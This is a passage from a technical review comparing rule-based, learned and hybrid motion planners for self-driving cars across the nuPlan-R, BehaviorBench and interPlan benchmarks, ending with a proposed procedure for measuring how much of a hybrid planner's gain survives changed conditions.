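PDM-Closed fits its benchmark closely. The same rule generates its candidates and drives the surrounding traffic. Dauner and colleagues write that its scoring function "closely resembles the nuPlan evaluation metrics". It also predicts its own car's motion with the same steering controller, vehicle model and parameters as the simulator, whereas a real car would deviate from the prediction. The choice of constants also affects performance. When the researchers reduced the plain IDM planner's acceleration constant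 from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its score in IDM traffic fell from 77 to 54.

The group also built PDM-Hybrid, which adds a neural network that corrects the planned path. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, concludes that hybrid methods appear to be the most effective. But PDM-Hybrid's driving results are essentially those of its rules, because the network changes only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first two seconds. The correction doubled the score for predicting where the human driver went, from 42 to 84, but left the two driving scores unchanged at 92 and 93.

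### nuPlan-R and the lead that disappeared

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise step by step into a plausible movement. To save computing time and keep the traffic realistic, the network controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, judged by their distance, relative speed and direction. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

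The table shows results on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner are learned planners that imitate human driving. The figures for fully recorded traffic come from *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

| Planner | IDM traffic | nuPlan-R traffic | Fully recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 62.26 | 57.49 | 56 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 65 |
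| PDM-Hybrid | 76.07 | 67.44 | not reported |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 | 69 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 75 |

On the hard set of scenarios, PDM-Hybrid led Diffusion-Planner by 7.2 points in IDM traffic but trailed it by 8.3 in nuPlan-R. On a random selection of scenarios, its lead shrank from 8.1 points in IDM traffic to 2.0 in nuPlan-R. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners may benefit from the simplified behaviour of IDM traffic. However, not every learned planner scored higher in nuPlan-R, and RasterModel, an older one, fell from 52.44 to 51.12 on the hard set.

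In the last column, where all the traffic replays recordings and nobody reacts to the planner, Diffusion-Planner also beats PDM-Closed by about 10 points. nuPlan-R replays recordings for most vehicles, so the recorded traffic may explain more of the reversal than the learned reactions do. Recorded traffic favours a car that drives as the original human driver did, because the other drivers were responding to that human. The score for replaying the human's drive rose from 68.80 in IDM traffic to 85.85 in nuPlan-R, and planners trained by imitation probably share some of this advantage.

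The choice of test scenarios also affects how planners compare. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, explain that the designers of Test14-hard ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 on which it performed worst. This selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against planners that make different mistakes.

The nuPlan-R results are good evidence that the rules' lead depended on the traffic. They provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the learned parts of both PDM-Hybrid and Diffusion-Planner were trained to imitate human drivers.

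### BehaviorBench: one hybrid in eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) introduces a more direct test, BehaviorBench, which measures how planners cope with unfamiliar drivers. It contains two sets of 1,000 scenarios each, taken from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. One set is selected at random, and the other contains the scenarios with the highest interactivity scores. A scenario's score rises with the number of crossing paths, near-collisions, nearby vehicles and sudden manoeuvres, and is halved if the car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

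The researchers ran every planner in eight kinds of traffic: IDM, recorded drivers, a network called SMART that imitates human drivers, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed versions of a second such policy. The second policy takes its reward weights as input, so the researchers can change its driving style without retraining.

Their own planner is a rules-first hybrid. It scores PDM-Closed's 15 candidates and executes the best one. If all of them score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, a learned policy takes over. The planner then simulates the policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and chooses the one with the best result. The policy was trained with PPO, the policy gradient method described earlier, controlling all the cars in a scene at once. It received a reward for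 reaching its goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score is

0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · alignment with the lane + 0.3 · closeness to the lane's centre,

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100. The gain is the hybrid's lead over the better of its two components.

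| Traffic | Rules alone, interactive | Policy alone, interactive | Hybrid, interactive | Gain, interactive | Gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Policy's training traffic | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | −0.2 | 4.4 |
| SMART | 30.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Recorded | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Aggressive | 34.0 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Normal | 29.6 | 54.1 | 61.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
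| Cautious | 16.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Mixed | 24.6 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

On the interactive scenarios, the hybrid matched the policy in the traffic the policy had trained with and did better than it in all other traffic. On the random scenarios, where the rules were the better component, the hybrid was ahead in all eight kinds of traffic. The gain is therefore not specific to IDM traffic, where it was rather small. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the 1.8-point gain is roughly 1.3 points, so that gain could be due to chance, but the 5.5-point gain in aggressive traffic is too large to be explained that way.

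But the average score does not show a loss on the interactive scenarios. The next table gives the percentage of these scenarios in which each controller reached its goal and the percentage in which it caused a collision.

| Traffic | Goal, rules | Goal, policy | Goal, hybrid | Collisions, rules | Collisions, policy | Collisions, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.8 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
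| Policy's training traffic | 30.6 | 96.9 | 84.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Aggressive | 35.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recorded | 21.2 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 14.6 |

The policy alone reached its goal more often than the hybrid in all eight kinds of traffic. The hybrid still scored higher because it drove more comfortably and kept closer to its lane, two things the policy's reward had ignored. The rules alone often had the fewest collisions. In recorded traffic, the hybrid caused nearly five times as many collisions as the rules, although some of these might not have happened if the other drivers had been able to react.

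It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rules. The hybrid ranks the policy's eight actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula, a step the policy doesn't have when it runs alone. A fair comparison would include the policy with the ranking but without PDM-Closed's candidates. Distelzweig and colleagues also used the same two sets of scenarios to compare different numbers of actions and forecast lengths and to produce the final results, which may make those results slightly optimistic.

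The experiments also show that a policy can overfit to its opponents. The policy had learned to rely on other cars behaving as it would. It caused collisions in 0.5% of the interactive scenarios in the traffic it trained with, compared with 4.0% in IDM traffic. Training for longer, up to 100 billion steps, didn't close this gap.

### interPlan and the value of better rules

A planner may have to generalise not only to new traffic but also to situations for which its designers gave it no suitable manoeuvre. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a test of such situations made by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, including construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic.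 In some of the lane-change scenarios, other drivers don't brake until the planner's car is completely in their lane.

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan. It scored 74 when it only had to move over slightly to pass a parked car, 18 at construction sites and zero at accident sites. None of its candidates moves the car more than 1 metre from the centre of its lane, so it could not change lanes whatever the scoring weights. In the lane-change scenarios it never reached the required lane, but it still scored 62 because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. All five learned planners in the original comparison scored lower overall, between 4 and 25.

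Some low scores are caused by the simulator rather than the planner. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulation had failed, for instance by starting the car off the road. In another eight, the IDM traffic was unrealistically dangerous, for instance running a red light. A test set built from one planner's failures can therefore include many scenarios in which the simulator was at fault.

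*SAH-Drive* (Fan and colleagues) combines PDM-Closed with a diffusion model that proposes bolder manoeuvres, and switches between them according to their recent scores. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) first improved the rules in *RAD-LAD*. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, favours paths that end nearer the destination, and may break minor traffic rules to get around a blockage. It also uses a library of manoeuvres from recorded human driving. They then added LAD, a planner based on a small language model, to propose more candidate paths.

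The table compares these hybrids and the one from BehaviorBench with their components on interPlan.

| Hybrid | Rules alone | Learned planner alone | Hybrid | Gain over the better component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with PPO | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 1.1 |
| SAH-Drive | 40 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| RAD-LAD | 72 | 40 | 74 | 2 |

Each hybrid beat its better component by only one or two points, and a single scenario can change the average score by 1.25 points. RAD-LAD scored 32 points more than PDM-Closed, but the new rules account for 30 of them. PDM-Closed evidently scored poorly on interPlan in large part because it lacked a few manoeuvres that engineers could write by hand.

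Small differences between studies should also be interpreted cautiously. PDM-Closed scored 48 on the ten jaywalker scenarios in Hallgarten and colleagues' test and 29 when Fan and colleagues ran it themselves, a 19-point gap that amounts to about two scenarios.

The new rules may also have been overfitted, since their designers already knew where PDM-Closed failed. Ghosh and colleagues developed RAD's components on interPlan scenarios that didn't overlap with the test set. The full version scored 93 on those scenarios and 72 on the test set, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. As evidence against overfitting, they cite Val14, where RAD scored 92.31 and PDM-Closed 92.12. Another table in the same paper gives PDM-Closed 93.20, which would make RAD slightly worse on routine driving. The difference is small either way, so RAD improved on difficult scenes without losing much on ordinary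 ones. SAH-Drive's flexibility lowered its scores more: in IDM traffic it scored 90 on Val14, where PDM-Closed scored 92, and 87 on a random test set, where PDM-Closed scored 91.

### Why the studies reach different results

In nuPlan-R, PDM-Hybrid lost its lead outside IDM traffic, whereas in BehaviorBench another hybrid gained more in non-IDM traffic. These results are compatible because the two hybrids use their learned parts differently. PDM-Hybrid's learned part has almost no influence on the driving, so it can't compensate when the rules do badly in new traffic. The hybrid in BehaviorBench gives its learned policy control exactly when the rules have no acceptable candidate.

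The studies also make different comparisons. Peng and colleagues compared a hybrid with separate learned planners, so their results show which system drives better in a given simulator. Distelzweig and colleagues showed what the combination adds by comparing a hybrid with its own components. A hybrid can outperform both of its components and still perform worse than an unrelated planner.

The two studies agree on one point. On BehaviorBench's random scenarios, the rules' lead over the policy was largest in IDM traffic, at 4.9 points, and only 0.8 in cautious traffic. This pattern doesn't appear in the interactive scenarios, where the policy was far ahead in every kind of traffic. Whether rules or learning look better thus depends on the scenarios as much as on the drivers.

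The scoring formulas also differ. nuPlan gives credit for partial progress, so a cautious planner that never completes a lane change can score well. In BehaviorBench, the same planner scores zero whenever it fails to reach its goal, which is why PDM-Closed's scores are much lower there.

### How to measure the gain that survives

An engineer needs to know how much of a hybrid's advantage remains when conditions change. Let H, R and P be the scores of the hybrid, the rules alone and the policy alone. The gain is

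G = H − max(R, P),

and the retained gain is G in the new conditions divided by G in the conditions used for tuning. The engineer has to run all three controllers again in the new conditions, because a drop in the hybrid's score may only mean that the new scenarios are harder. The following numbers are invented.

| Test | Rules | Policy | Hybrid | Gain | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning scenarios | 70 | 65 | 80 | 10 | – |
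| Fresh scenarios, same traffic | 69 | 65 | 77 | 8 | 80% |
| Fresh scenarios, new traffic | 60 | 66 | 70 | 4 | 40% |
| The same after retuning the rules | 67 | 66 | 75 | 8 | 80% |

The hybrid's score falls by only an eighth in new traffic, from 80 to 70, but its gain falls by 60%. A third of the lost gain is already missing on fresh scenarios with the old traffic, so that part comes from overfitting to particular scenes. The rest comes from the change of traffic, and retuning recovers all of it, which suggests that the rules are sound and only their parameters need to change. If retuning didn't help, the rules might lack a manoeuvre, as PDM-Closed's did on interPlan.

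A full test could proceed as follows:

1. List every number and manoeuvre that somebody chose by hand, along with the scenarios used to choose it. Then freeze the rules and the policy.
2. Run all three controllers on the tuning scenarios and on fresh scenarios of the same kind, with the same starting scenes and random seeds.
3. Change the traffic alone. Include recorded drivers, a learned model of human driving, and aggressive and cautious drivers. At least one kind should be new to both the rules and the policy.
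4. Change the map alone. With nuPlan, for example, an engineer could tune and train in three cities and test in the fourth. The BehaviorBench group's nuPlan results don't test this, because their policy for those runs had trained on nuPlan's maps.
5. Change the physical parameters alone, such as braking strength, response delay and sensor error. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed and the strongest recent nuPlan planners all receive perfect information about their surroundings, which no real car has.
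6. Change everything together, since a rule may tolerate weak brakes or aggressive drivers but not both.
7. Move each threshold and weight up and down by, say, 20%, in the old conditions and the new ones. If a small change removes the gain, or the best value moves a long way, the rule depends heavily on its tuning.
8. Retune the rules on some of the new scenarios and test them on the rest.

At every step, the engineer should report collisions and completed journeys separately from the score, especially if the controller uses the same scoring formula to choose its actions. Looking at individual failures also helps, because an average would not have revealed that SafetyNet's rules set no minimum distance from the dividing line.

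The retained gain is unreliable when the original gain is small. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenarios, the hybrid's gain was 1.8 points in IDM traffic and 5.5 in aggressive traffic, a retained gain of about 300%. That percentage mostly reflects the small, uncertain gain in IDM traffic. The engineer should therefore report both gains in points, with a confidence interval for each. To get an interval, the engineer can draw scenarios at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculate the gain for all three controllers on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several scenarios come from the same recorded drive, the engineer should draw whole drives instead, because scenes a few seconds apart are not independent tests.
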